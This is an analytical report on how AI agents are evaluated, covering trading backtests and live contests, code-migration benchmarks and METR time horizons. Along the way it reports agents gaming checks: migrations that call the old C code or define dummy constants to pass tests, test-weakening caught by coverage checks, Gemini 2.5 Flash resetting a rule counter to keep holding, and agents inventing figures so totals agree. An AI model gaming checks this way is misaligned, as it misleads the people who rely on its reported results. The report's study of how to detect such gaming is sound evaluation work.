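To keep a model from remembering the test period, researchers can train it using only text from before that period. But the resulting model is different from the one a firm would use, and usually weaker. *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* (Koijen and Levy, 2026) describes a deeper problem, which it calls technological look-ahead bias. The transformer, the design behind current language models, became public in 2017. A backtest that uses a language model to trade in 2015 therefore gives the trader a tool that no real trader had. If other traders had also had it, prices would have been different.

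Researchers can use current models unchanged if they test them only on data from after the training cutoff. But that period is short, and it starts again with each new model. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) calls this a trap, because long backtests are misleading and periods after the cutoff are too short for reliable conclusions. It proposes using a prompt to bring out what the model remembers, then subtracting the influence of those memories from the model's scores for each possible next word. This can correct only for memories that the prompt brings out.

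A third approach is masking, in which researchers replace company names and dates with neutral labels. The agent sees the real price movements of "asset_0006" without being told which company it is. A model might still recognise a distinctive price pattern, so researchers need to test the mask too. Masking also removes information that an analyst would legitimately use, such as what a company sells.

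Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested their mask by asking ten models to identify 200 combinations of a Chinese share and a date. The best model included the right company among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model got both the company and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases.

Hiding company names and dates changed how the model Step-3.5-Flash explained its trades but hardly changed its returns. With names visible, its explanations described one company as a "liquor leader" and another as a defensive utility, although it had received only price and volume data. With names hidden, they discussed recent returns and volatility. When the agent could use research tools, its median return across short test periods was −2.11% with names and dates visible and −1.83% with them hidden. Most of these periods were not safely after the model's cutoff,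 so memory could have helped but apparently didn't. A company's reputation can influence a model's decisions even when the model doesn't remember enough to profit from them. Zhu and colleagues made this comparison with only one model, so others could still gain more from memory.

### Apparent returns under stricter tests

Even without look-ahead bias, a backtest can exaggerate an agent's ability if researchers choose shares and dates that happen to suit the agent. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a backtesting system called FINSABER to correct for this. It covers 2004 to 2024 and selects from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later left the stock market.

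FinMem, a trading agent, had reportedly gained 62% on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. In a repeat of that test, it gained 20% when it ran on GPT-4o mini and 5% on GPT-4o. The repeat was only approximate because the original study hadn't given its exact trading costs. Both results beat holding Tesla, which lost 20%, but FinMem did worse than holding Netflix and Microsoft shares.

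The advantage disappeared over the longer period. When tested on five randomly selected companies at a time, the agents did worse than buying and holding the same shares would have.

| Strategy | Average annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 |

Li, Kim and colleagues also estimated alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market does not explain. FinAgent's alpha was 6.57% when it traded shares that had recently risen strongly. An alpha that high would be excellent, but its p-value was 0.35, so luck alone would produce an alpha at least that far from zero about a third of the time.

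FINSABER doesn't remove what GPT-4o has memorized. Li, Kim and colleagues argue that this strengthens their result, because memory should have helped the agents and they still did worse than buying and holding. The argument is persuasive for these two agents. The result is consistent with the finding that models have memorized past prices, since the quiz covered well-known shares and events, and a model has probably memorized less about a random company in 2006. Both agents are old by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of what a 2026 model could do.

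Zhu and colleagues masked names and dates when they tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Ten models traded shares in the CSI300, an index of large Chinese companies, in a simulation covering January 2024 to April 2026. Five of them beat the index, which rose 36.9%. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest return, 85.3%.

The researchers then divided each return into three parts: the movement of the market, the effect of holding certain types of share (such as volatile ones), and stock-picking alpha, which is the remainder. For Qwen3.6-Plus, averaged over several runs, the market contributed 41.8 points, the types of share it held contributed 29.2, and stock-picking alpha was -0.7. Nine of the ten models had negative stock-picking alpha, and the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, had 0.2 points.

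This is good evidence that the winners were not especially good at choosing between similar companies. It is weaker evidence that they had no skill at all, because holding volatile shares during a rally is also an investment decision. But that decision doesn't require a frontier model. A conventional machine-learning model trained on older price data returned 86.6% in the same test, with less risk.

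Even 2.3 years is too short to confirm Qwen's lead over the index. Its information ratio, a Sharpe ratio measured against the index instead of the risk-free rate, was 0.48. That gives a t-statistic of about 0.7, and reaching 2 would take 17 years at the same information ratio.

A second masked test shows how much the choice of year can matter. In *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026), a trading system had a Sharpe ratio of 0.34 in 2024, far below the US market's 1.70. In 2025, its ratio was 1.02 and the market's was 0.54.

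### Alpha Arena

In October 2025 the startup Nof1 began a live contest called Alpha Arena. It gave six models $10,000 each to trade contracts that follow the prices of six cryptocurrencies. The models traded without human intervention and could use leverage, which means taking a position larger than the money behind it.

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a trading test in which, every two to three minutes, each model received recent prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news. The model could then buy, sell, hold or close a position. For each trade it had to choose the size and leverage, state its confidence and set an exit plan.

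Leverage can change a trading result quickly. In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth about $10,300 and bought roughly $67,000 of exposure to bitcoin. The price rose 2.6% over the next 16 hours, and the model earned $1,755, or 17% of the account. A fall of the same size would have lost about as much.

The contest ended on 3 November after 17 days. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports these results:

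| Model | Profit or loss |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 |

Another news site, ForkLog, reports the same figures for the two winners but different figures for the other models, including a $4,201 loss for Claude. Both sites rank GPT-5 last.

The results had looked much more impressive on 27 October, a week before the contest ended, when both Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, Magnus Ross (2025) simulated a strategy that traded the same cryptocurrencies at random, with similar leverage and frequency. About 10% of the random runs did as well as the best model had by that point.

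Ten percent is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and it is the chance for a single random trader. If six traders each had an independent 10% chance of doing that well, at least one would succeed 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). The real figure would probably be lower, because the models traded the same few cryptocurrencies and tended to win or lose together. But 27 October was the contest's high point, and picking the best date makes a lucky result more likely.

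Prices then turned, and most of the gains disappeared. Ross found that the final results also looked like those of random trading. This doesn't prove that the models had no skill, since 17 days would be too short to detect a realistic amount of it. Ross also suggests that the setup may have held the models back by giving them only lists of numbers.

### Repeated contests and Agentic Trader

Nof1 repeated the experiment with US technology shares in late 2025. Eight models took part in four two-week contests and received $10,000 for each. In one contest, the models were told how their rivals were doing, and in others they had to trade defensively or with high leverage. A Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of the money overall. Grok 4.20 had the best single result.

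The 32 results aren't independent, because the models traded similar shares in the same weeks. Still, they make it unlikely that the first contest's losses were just bad luck with cryptocurrencies. The same story cites the blog Flat Circle, which counted 11 public trading contests for AI models. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two, so readers learn very little from a headline about a contest's winner.

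The University of Hong Kong's business school ran a longer test, called Agentic Trader, for six weeks from April 2026. Ten models each started with $100,000 and traded currencies, precious metals and a US share index using live market data. Returns ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen3.5 Plus to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek V3.2, according to the school's announcement, *Testing AI in the Real World*. However, one passage lists Kimi K2.5 as having the strongest return, which contradicts the announcement's ranking. The announcement does not specify whether the money was real.

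HKU Business School concludes that the models that do best on reasoning and coding tests are not necessarily the best traders. That may be true, but six weeks of returns can't establish it, because a ranking produced mostly by luck would also differ from the rankings on those tests. The researchers warn against treating the results as a measure of long-term investment ability.

Qwen models came first in Alpha Arena's first season, in Agentic Trader and in the masked Chinese backtest. They were three different models in three different markets, and the backtest showed no stock-picking ability, so these wins may not reflect real skill. Grok had the best result in Nof1's repeat. DeepSeek models came second in Alpha Arena and last in Agentic Trader.

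### What live contests can show

A model's trading habits are much easier to measure than its skill. In Alpha Arena's first season, a model made roughly 10,000 decisions in 17 days, so researchers could learn how often it traded and how much it risked long before they could tell whether it was skilled.

The models' trading habits differed widely even with identical instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely bet on falling prices, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often did. Qwen took the largest positions and reported the highest confidence, but the models' stated confidence had no clear connection to their results. In Nof1's later contest where models had information about their rivals, Qwen placed 1,418 trades and Grok 4.20 only 158. A firm could use such findings to decide what limits to put on an agent, if the habits persist in the firm's own harness.

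Qwen paid $1,654 in fees during Alpha Arena's first season, equal to about three quarters of its final profit. In trial runs before the contest, the models made so many small trades that fees dominated the results. Nof1 responded by telling them to make fewer, larger trades with clear exit plans. The contest results therefore reflect both the models and the instructions that had already corrected their overtrading.

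Nof1 also found failures to follow rules. In one version of the trial, the rules barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. It submitted a new trading plan to reset the count, then went back to holding. Its private reasoning had favored holding throughout. In another trial, several models misread price lists that ran from newest to oldest, although the prompt explained the order. Reversing the lists fixed the problem, so a small formatting choice could change which model wins.

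The contest was less informative about consistency over time, because the models could see none of their earlier decisions except the plans attached to their open positions. Claude followed one exit plan through 443 consecutive checks, but an agent without a record of its past trades has little chance to learn from its mistakes.

Nof1 makes a reasonable case for these contests despite their being short. Models can't memorise future prices as they can a fixed benchmark. Live trading also involves fees and opponents who may know more, both of which simulations can miss, and outsiders can check every trade on the exchange's public record. During the first season, Nof1 said that it didn't expect the models to do well, that early successes might be luck and that one season could not identify the best trading model.

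Nof1 also has a commercial interest in the results. Its main business is software for building trading agents, and its founder, Jay Azhang, says models need a sophisticated harness to have any chance of making money. The evidence of overtrading and misread data gives some support to that view, but none of these contests compared the same models with and without such a harness.

Public contests could also understate what AI can do in professional trading. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, points out that the agents lack the private research and fast execution that a hedge fund has. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects that anyone who finds a profitable AI strategy will keep it secret. The newest models in these contests and backtests date from the first half of 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

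### Using more predictions instead of more years

Koijen and Levy avoid the long wait by testing predictions instead of profits. In their live benchmark, a model reads a company's earnings announcement and predicts how the share price will react, usually within a day. More than 2,000 companies make one each quarter. If each prediction were independent, one quarter would be enough to detect a model that explained as little as 0.2% of the variation in price reactions. In practice it would take longer, because share prices in the same industry often move together.

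Koijen and Levy report that the best systems explained close to 20% of the variation, compared with 8% for standard methods. Part of the improvement came from letting the models revise their instructions after seeing their errors. One model learned that investors usually expect good results, so a record profit may not raise the share price.

This is much stronger evidence of financial understanding than a two-week profit, and look-ahead bias can't explain it because the announcements are new. But explaining a price reaction is easier than profiting from it, because other traders may already have moved the price by the time a model has read the announcement.

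## Software migration benchmarks graded by running the code

Moving a program to a new language, framework or set of dependencies should leave its behaviour unchanged. A framework is ready-made code that gives an application its structure, and dependencies are outside code that it uses. Unlike a trading strategy, a migration can be checked against a reference for correct behaviour, which is the old program. A grader can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results.

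The old program passes every test recorded from it, so an agent that returns the old code unchanged gets full marks. SWE-bench Verified doesn't have this problem, because at least one test fails until the agent fixes the bug.

### Two ways to pass without doing the work

Suppose a company wants to move a small billing program from C to Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors. The program reads an invoice, looks up an interest rate in a library and prints the late fee. A grader runs the C version on 1,000 invoices, records the fees and checks whether the Rust version prints the same ones.

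One agent writes a Rust file that passes each invoice to the old C function and prints its answer. All 1,000 fees match, but the C function still calculates them. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, call this failure blindness, where an agent gets full marks on tests of behaviour although no migration took place. Testing another 1,000 invoices wouldn't expose the problem, since the C function would get those right too.

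A second agent does rewrite the program but can't find the interest rate in the library's new version, so it sets the rate to zero. If every test invoice was paid on time, the correct fee is always zero and the program passes. Including invoices that were paid late would catch this mistake.

*TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita and colleagues, 2026) calls such answers spurious solutions and describes one from Claude Sonnet 4. An update to a library for managing network devices had moved some constants that a program needed. The model tried several possible locations, gave up and defined dummy constants, which were enough to pass the program's limited tests.

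### Passing the project's own tests

The loosest standard is that a project's existing tests pass. TimeMachine-bench applies it to Python projects that stopped working because their dependencies changed. To recreate an old environment, the researchers prevent the installer from using any package released after a chosen date. They then move the date forward to July 2025 and run the tests again. Of the projects that had passed in the old environment, 36.8% failed at least one test in the new one.

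Given one attempt at each of 100 tasks that a programmer had checked by hand, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 99 and GPT-5 solved 91. Agents could run the tests up to ten times during an attempt but could not edit them. The median fix was two lines, and the programmer had needed less than 15 minutes for 64 of the tasks.

The researchers also measured the share of an agent's changed lines that the programmer had also changed, counting failed tasks as zero. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 78% and GPT-5 54%, partly because GPT-5 often put the end of an edit in the wrong place and left duplicate lines. Unnecessary changes add to review time even if the tests pass.

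*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) adds a check for agents that weaken the tests. Its 228 projects work on Java 8 but fail on Java 17. A successful migration must compile, pass all the original tests, and keep test coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during testing, within five percentage points of the original. If an agent removed the billing program's tests for overdue invoices, the fee calculation would no longer run during testing and coverage would fall.

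The five-point limit comes from an audit of 50 migration attempts. Legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points, and every drop above five points came from a shortcut. But many shortcuts lowered coverage by less than five points, so this check misses them.

| Model or tool | Compiled | Also passed tests | Also kept coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 63.2% | 52.3% |
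| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 34.2% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.9% | 13.7% | 10.7% |
| OpenRewrite | 54.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

The coverage check rejected about one in six of the Gemini 2.5 Flash migrations that had passed the tests. It can detect other problems as well as cheating. In one project that o3-mini migrated, an important component failed to load, but the application logged the error and carried on, so the test passed. The check caught the problem because coverage fell. The low score for OpenRewrite, which applies fixed rules written by programmers, is a little unfair because the tool is meant to save developers time, and they normally finish the migration themselves.

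These models are all from 2025 or earlier. Amazon Science's *Leaderboard* for MigrationBench, a similar Java test, lists the somewhat newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 first, with 53.33% on 300 projects in the harder version of the test, where agents update the dependencies as well as Java itself.

### Building, starting and using the application

Code that compiles may still fail to start. *ScarfBench* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on migrating business applications between the Java frameworks Spring, Jakarta EE and Quarkus. Expert developers wrote each of 34 applications in all three frameworks. An agent receives one version and has to produce another, which gives six directions per application and 204 tasks in total.

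The agent's version must compile and then start in a container, an isolated environment with everything the application needs. The grader then tests it from outside, as a browser or another program would use it. A version that fails one stage scores zero on the later stages. All three expert versions pass the same tests, which is good evidence that the tests don't require one particular way of writing the code.

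In May 2026, Pavuluri and colleagues reported results for five agents, each of which tried every task once. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest test score on the 174 tasks from small applications, at 15.3%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest on the 30 tasks from larger ones, at 12.2%. Only one migration passed all of its tests, so these percentages must be average shares of tests passed.

The choice of check also affects which model looks best. On small applications, 93% of Claude Opus 4.6's migrations compiled but only 28% started, while 87% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's compiled and 61% started. The agents in these runs had a folder of written guidance. Without it, Claude's compile rate fell to 47%, but its test pass rate rose from 7% to 12%. Checking only whether the code compiled would therefore make the guidance look very helpful.

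One success in 204 tasks probably understates how much useful work the agents did. An error in a configuration file can prevent an application from starting even when the rest of the migration is correct. Among small applications that started but failed tests, between a third and 62% of the failures were network or infrastructure problems, depending on the agent. A wrong address, for example, could make every test fail. Correcting an address is much less work than rewriting the application, although the application is useless to a company until people can reach it. However, contamination may have raised the scores, since the applications come from public code.

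### Checking that the old code is gone

None of these checks would reliably reject the Rust file that calls the old C function, so SWE Refactor Bench begins with an audit. The benchmark has 20 migrations of open-source software, such as rewriting the compression library zlib from C to Java. Agents have 6 to 30 hours for each task and no internet access.

A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the old and new code and answers a list of questions, such as whether the build still compiles any C. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts. If the migration fails on any question, the whole migration scores zero. The migration must then pass every test recorded from the original program, more than 6,000 per task on average.

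By August 2026, Hong and colleagues had tested eight models at various effort settings in 520 runs. Of these, 118 passed every recorded test, so a grader with no audit would have accepted them. But 30 of the 118 failed the audit and so were cases of blindness.

At least five of those 30 had replaced the old code. They were rewrites of cmark, a program that formats text, from C to Rust. The Rust followed the C statement by statement and managed memory by hand in the same way, so it did not provide the memory safety that justified the move. A company that only wanted to stop using a C compiler might be satisfied with such a rewrite, so the number of failed migrations depends partly on what the migration is for.

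Two researchers from outside the project judged 156 of the runs without seeing the model judge's verdicts. They agreed with it in 89.7% of cases, and the judge was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements. The audit therefore seems to reject some genuine migrations but rarely accepts a fake one. Most of those 14 runs would have failed the recorded tests anyway.

A much larger group of runs, 252, passed the audit but changed the program's behaviour, though many came close to passing every test. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the tests, but only 26% passed them all. Four models that rewrote the same website each failed one test out of 21,769. The old site's home page ended up at an address ending in "/#/" and the new one's address ended in "/", which would break saved links. Hong and colleagues argue that a replacement has to be exact because other people's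 software may depend on any detail. That standard is reasonable for a widely used library, but a company with its own staff and tests might accept a migration with one known fault and fix it.

### Searching for differences that the tests missed

The 88 runs that passed both the audit and the tests went on to a third stage. Six coding agents received the old and new versions of the program and had an hour each to find a difference in behaviour. They had to submit a test that the old program passes and the new one fails, and the failure had to occur three times in a row.

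The agents found differences in 60 of the 88, typically in about 17 minutes. One case was a library that reads data files, which a model had moved from the language Go to Zig. The old version accepted a comma as the decimal point in a time, as in "21:59:43,10", but the new version treated the same value as ordinary text. The benchmark's designers had not thought to test this.

That left 28 accepted runs out of 520, or 5.4%, and no run succeeded on 13 of the 20 tasks. The published score is more generous than this pass rate. For a run that reaches the third stage, it is

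0.4 + 0.6 × s/6

where s is the number of agents that find no difference. Every other run scores zero. A migration in which three of the six agents find a fault therefore scores 0.7. The final score is the average over the tasks, multiplied by 100.

| Model, at its best setting | Score | Accepted runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.5 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 19.5 | 2 |
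| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10.5 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 10.0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 6.5 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna scored slightly higher than Qwen 3.8 Max, although none of Luna's migrations were accepted. Picking each model's best setting also favours models tested at several settings, much as Chatbot Arena favoured developers who tested many variants. Claude Opus 5 scored only 31.0 at its highest effort setting. Across its five settings, 16 of 100 runs were acceptable, which is still well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 5 of 120.

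The results of the third stage depend heavily on which agents search for faults. The two that ran on Claude Opus 5 each found faults in more than half of the migrations, while the other four each found faults in 22% to 26%. Without the two Opus 5 agents, 46 runs would have passed instead of 28. With stronger agents, the same migrations would score lower.

The benchmark has no human-written solutions, so it is also unclear how a good human migration would score. In METR's study, maintainers rejected some human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted. An expert's migration of zlib might fail too if six agents each spent an hour looking for differences.

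### Version upgrades that add features

A version upgrade can mean adapting a program to new versions of its dependencies, as in TimeMachine-bench, or writing the next version of the program itself. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests the second kind with 115 real upgrades from 17 open-source projects. The agent receives the old version and a description of the new features, typically five. The real upgrades changed a median of 3,700 lines in 51 files.

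RoadmapBench's tests distinguish the old version from the new one, because the old version lacks the new features and fails the tests for them. But the results are only indirect evidence about migrations, because the agent gets a detailed description of what to build, while in a migration it has to work out the required behaviour from the old code.

In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 39.1% of the upgrades, with one attempt and a two-hour limit for each. Claude Opus 4.6 came second and GPT-5.4 came third, with 29.6%. Opus 4.7 averaged 69.2% when each finished feature earned partial credit, weighted by difficulty. In a second harness, it completed 38.3% of the upgrades.

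Each of these tasks starts from code that people wrote. In *SWE-Chain* (2026), the agent instead upgrades a package through several releases in a row, starting each upgrade from the code it produced in the last one. This is closer to long-term maintenance, since a mistake in one release can cause problems in the next. Agents completed some upgrades but struggled to keep existing features working.

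### Scores in late 2026

Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) has results for much newer models. Each model rewrites 30 command-line programs in four other languages and 10 COBOL programs in Java. COBOL is an old language that many banks still use. The score is the share of hidden tests passed. A separate checker gives zero to any submission that calls the original program, contains hard-coded answers or isn't in the requested language. It would reject the Rust file that calls C, but a line-by-line copy like the ones of cmark might pass.

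| Model | Hidden tests passed, 29 October 2026 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8% | $75.83 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.2% | $57.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7% | $44.36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | $112.97 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.1% | $6.51 |

The benchmark has only 40 original programs, so the order of the top five could easily be due to chance, but GPT-6.1 Sol's price advantage is large. Progress since the spring has been rapid. GPT-5.4 scored 35.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 17.3%. Both were also tested on ScarfBench, so current models would probably do much better there too.

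Models still rarely reproduced a program's behaviour exactly. According to Vals AI, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to pass every hidden test for any of the 120 migrations between modern languages, and it did so for six. Vals AI's written analysis doesn't discuss Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon in this comparison and may predate their results. GPT-6 Astra passed at least half the tests for 89 migrations, compared with 73 for Fable 5. A company that plans to finish the work itself might prefer Astra, while one that wants a complete replacement for a small tool might do better with Fable 5.

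The overall score can also hide large differences between performance on modern languages and on COBOL. Vals AI gives modern languages three times the weight of COBOL, so readers can calculate the COBOL score from the overall and modern-language scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% on modern languages but only about 40% on COBOL, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47% and about 70%, respectively. The overall ranking would therefore mislead a bank choosing between them for COBOL work.

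On Vals AI's benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 1.5% on modern languages but about 60% on COBOL. On SWE Refactor Bench, it passed 93.9% of the recorded tests on average, more than any other model at any setting. The 1.5% is therefore more likely due to a poor fit with Vals AI's harness or its limits than to an inability to translate code. Vals AI has since replaced this version of its benchmark with v1.1, which has a different harness and revised tests.

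### What these benchmarks leave out

The programs in these tests are small compared with large companies' codebases. The biggest in SWE Refactor Bench is the database SQLite, with about 358,000 lines, while the codebase in Stripe's migration had 50 million. May and colleagues also point out that company software can depend on private code and require approvals that public projects don't have.

Companies often have to move data as well as code. The billing program may have years of invoices in its own file format, and the new version must read that format or convert the files without losing data. Vals AI's COBOL tasks test file formats and stored data, but none of these benchmarks tests whether an agent can convert a database while people are using it.

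These benchmarks also don't test a staged rollout, in which a company sends a small share of its work to the new version and keeps the old one ready in case of errors. Leaving this out could make agents look worse than they would be in practice, because a careful rollout can catch a mistake before it affects many customers. But a staged rollout also adds difficulties, such as ensuring that two versions of the billing program running at once don't charge the same customer twice.

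Companies often change frameworks to make their software start faster or use less memory, but ScarfBench measures neither. A migration could pass all of the benchmark's tests and still run more slowly than the program it replaced. Pavuluri and colleagues note that ScarfBench can also miss errors that depend on the timing of events.

The benchmarks pay somewhat more attention to maintainability. Vals AI has a reviewer rate the new code's readability, documentation, structure and style, but leaves the rating out of the score. The models that passed the most tests did not always write the best-rated code. A rating is also only a prediction of how hard the code will be for a company's programmers to change.

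Undocumented behaviour that users rely on is the hardest thing to test. A customer's accounting software might expect the billing program to list invoices in a certain order, although nobody promised that order. Of these benchmarks, only SWE Refactor Bench sends agents to search for differences in undocumented behaviour, and the agents can't tell which differences matter. The comma in the time "21:59:43,10" might affect nobody, or it might stop an important customer's files from loading. A company can look for the answer in records of how people use its software, but the agents in these tests don't have those records.

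## Very long runs and task length as a measure

SWE Refactor Bench gives an agent up to 30 hours for one migration, and some other tests run for days or weeks. A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. The agent also has to keep track of what it has already tried, usually with a context window too small to hold the whole history.

A task is long in this sense only if its parts depend on one another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system counts as one long task because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier ones.

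### When every step has to succeed

In the simplest model of a long task, each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the result, so the chance of success is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), while one that gets 99.9% right completes it about 90% of the time. The first agent has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and the second has the same chance on a 693-step task, which is ten times as long. A test of single steps would hardly show this difference.

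Real agents can notice and repair mistakes. If the first agent fixed nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 would leave an uncorrected mistake, and its success rate over 100 steps would also be about 90%. Quick feedback, such as an error message when code fails to compile, can therefore help as much as a more accurate model.

Agents can also build on a mistake they have missed. A wrong input in a financial model carries through to later figures. The agent may then invent values to make the totals agree, as some did in FrontierFinance (computer use). The steps are therefore not independent, because the first mistake makes others more likely.

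Task length is also only one source of difficulty. On METR tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused most failures, many more tasks would have had mixed results, so GPT-5 probably failed many tasks because they required something it could not do.

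### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses an agent's ability as a length of human work. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the suite has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

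An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β sets how sharply its chance of success falls each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. At that length the left side of the equation is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

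For example, an agent with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes, and an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), which introduced the measure, found the same ratio of roughly five to one. If every step had to succeed, the ratio would be about three to one. Real success rates therefore fall more gradually with task length than this simple model predicts, as they would if tasks of the same length varied a lot in difficulty.

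Firms often need much higher reliability than 80%. On the example agent's curve, the 99% horizon is under a minute, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Published values and their uncertainty

The original paper gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

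METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), includes longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week. The article also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

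Each horizon estimate is very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gives a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval from 5 to 66 hours. These intervals overlap so much that the increase from five hours to twelve could partly be noise. The upper limits are especially uncertain because METR needs failures to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

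METR's intervals leave out a further source of uncertainty, the human completion times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much better established than any one model's horizon, unless METR used more skilled people for its harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

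Equal increases in the horizon don't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so this problem mostly affects comparisons among older models.

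### Finding long enough tasks

In January 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It still had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Long tasks are expensive to time. If four people each spend 40 hours on a task at $150 an hour, timing that one task costs $24,000, and some of the four may fail. Researchers can ask an expert to estimate the time instead, but then the horizon depends on guesses for the long tasks used to measure the best models.

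The November update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, and some that need more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on tasks with automatic checks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do a week of work that needs this kind of judgement.

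### From METR's tasks to a firm's work

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour task may take them much less time. METR also warns that its human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knows the codebase might need a fraction of the time.

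Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are too artificial and the group of people too small and unrepresentative to support broad conclusions. For example, few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, whereas an agent at a payments company may have no chance to repair an incorrect transfer. The objection is strong against using the horizon to predict job losses but weaker against using it to compare models, since they all face the same tasks.

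METR's main time horizon is based mostly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It doesn't cover finance or separate migrations from other software work. METR's follow-up studies in other fields found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. The banking results suggest that in spring 2026 a finance horizon would have been much shorter than the software one. GPT-5.4 passed only 16% of BankerToolBench's five-hour tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 12-hour software horizon, scored lower. However, BankerToolBench's pass mark was stricter than many automatic checks.

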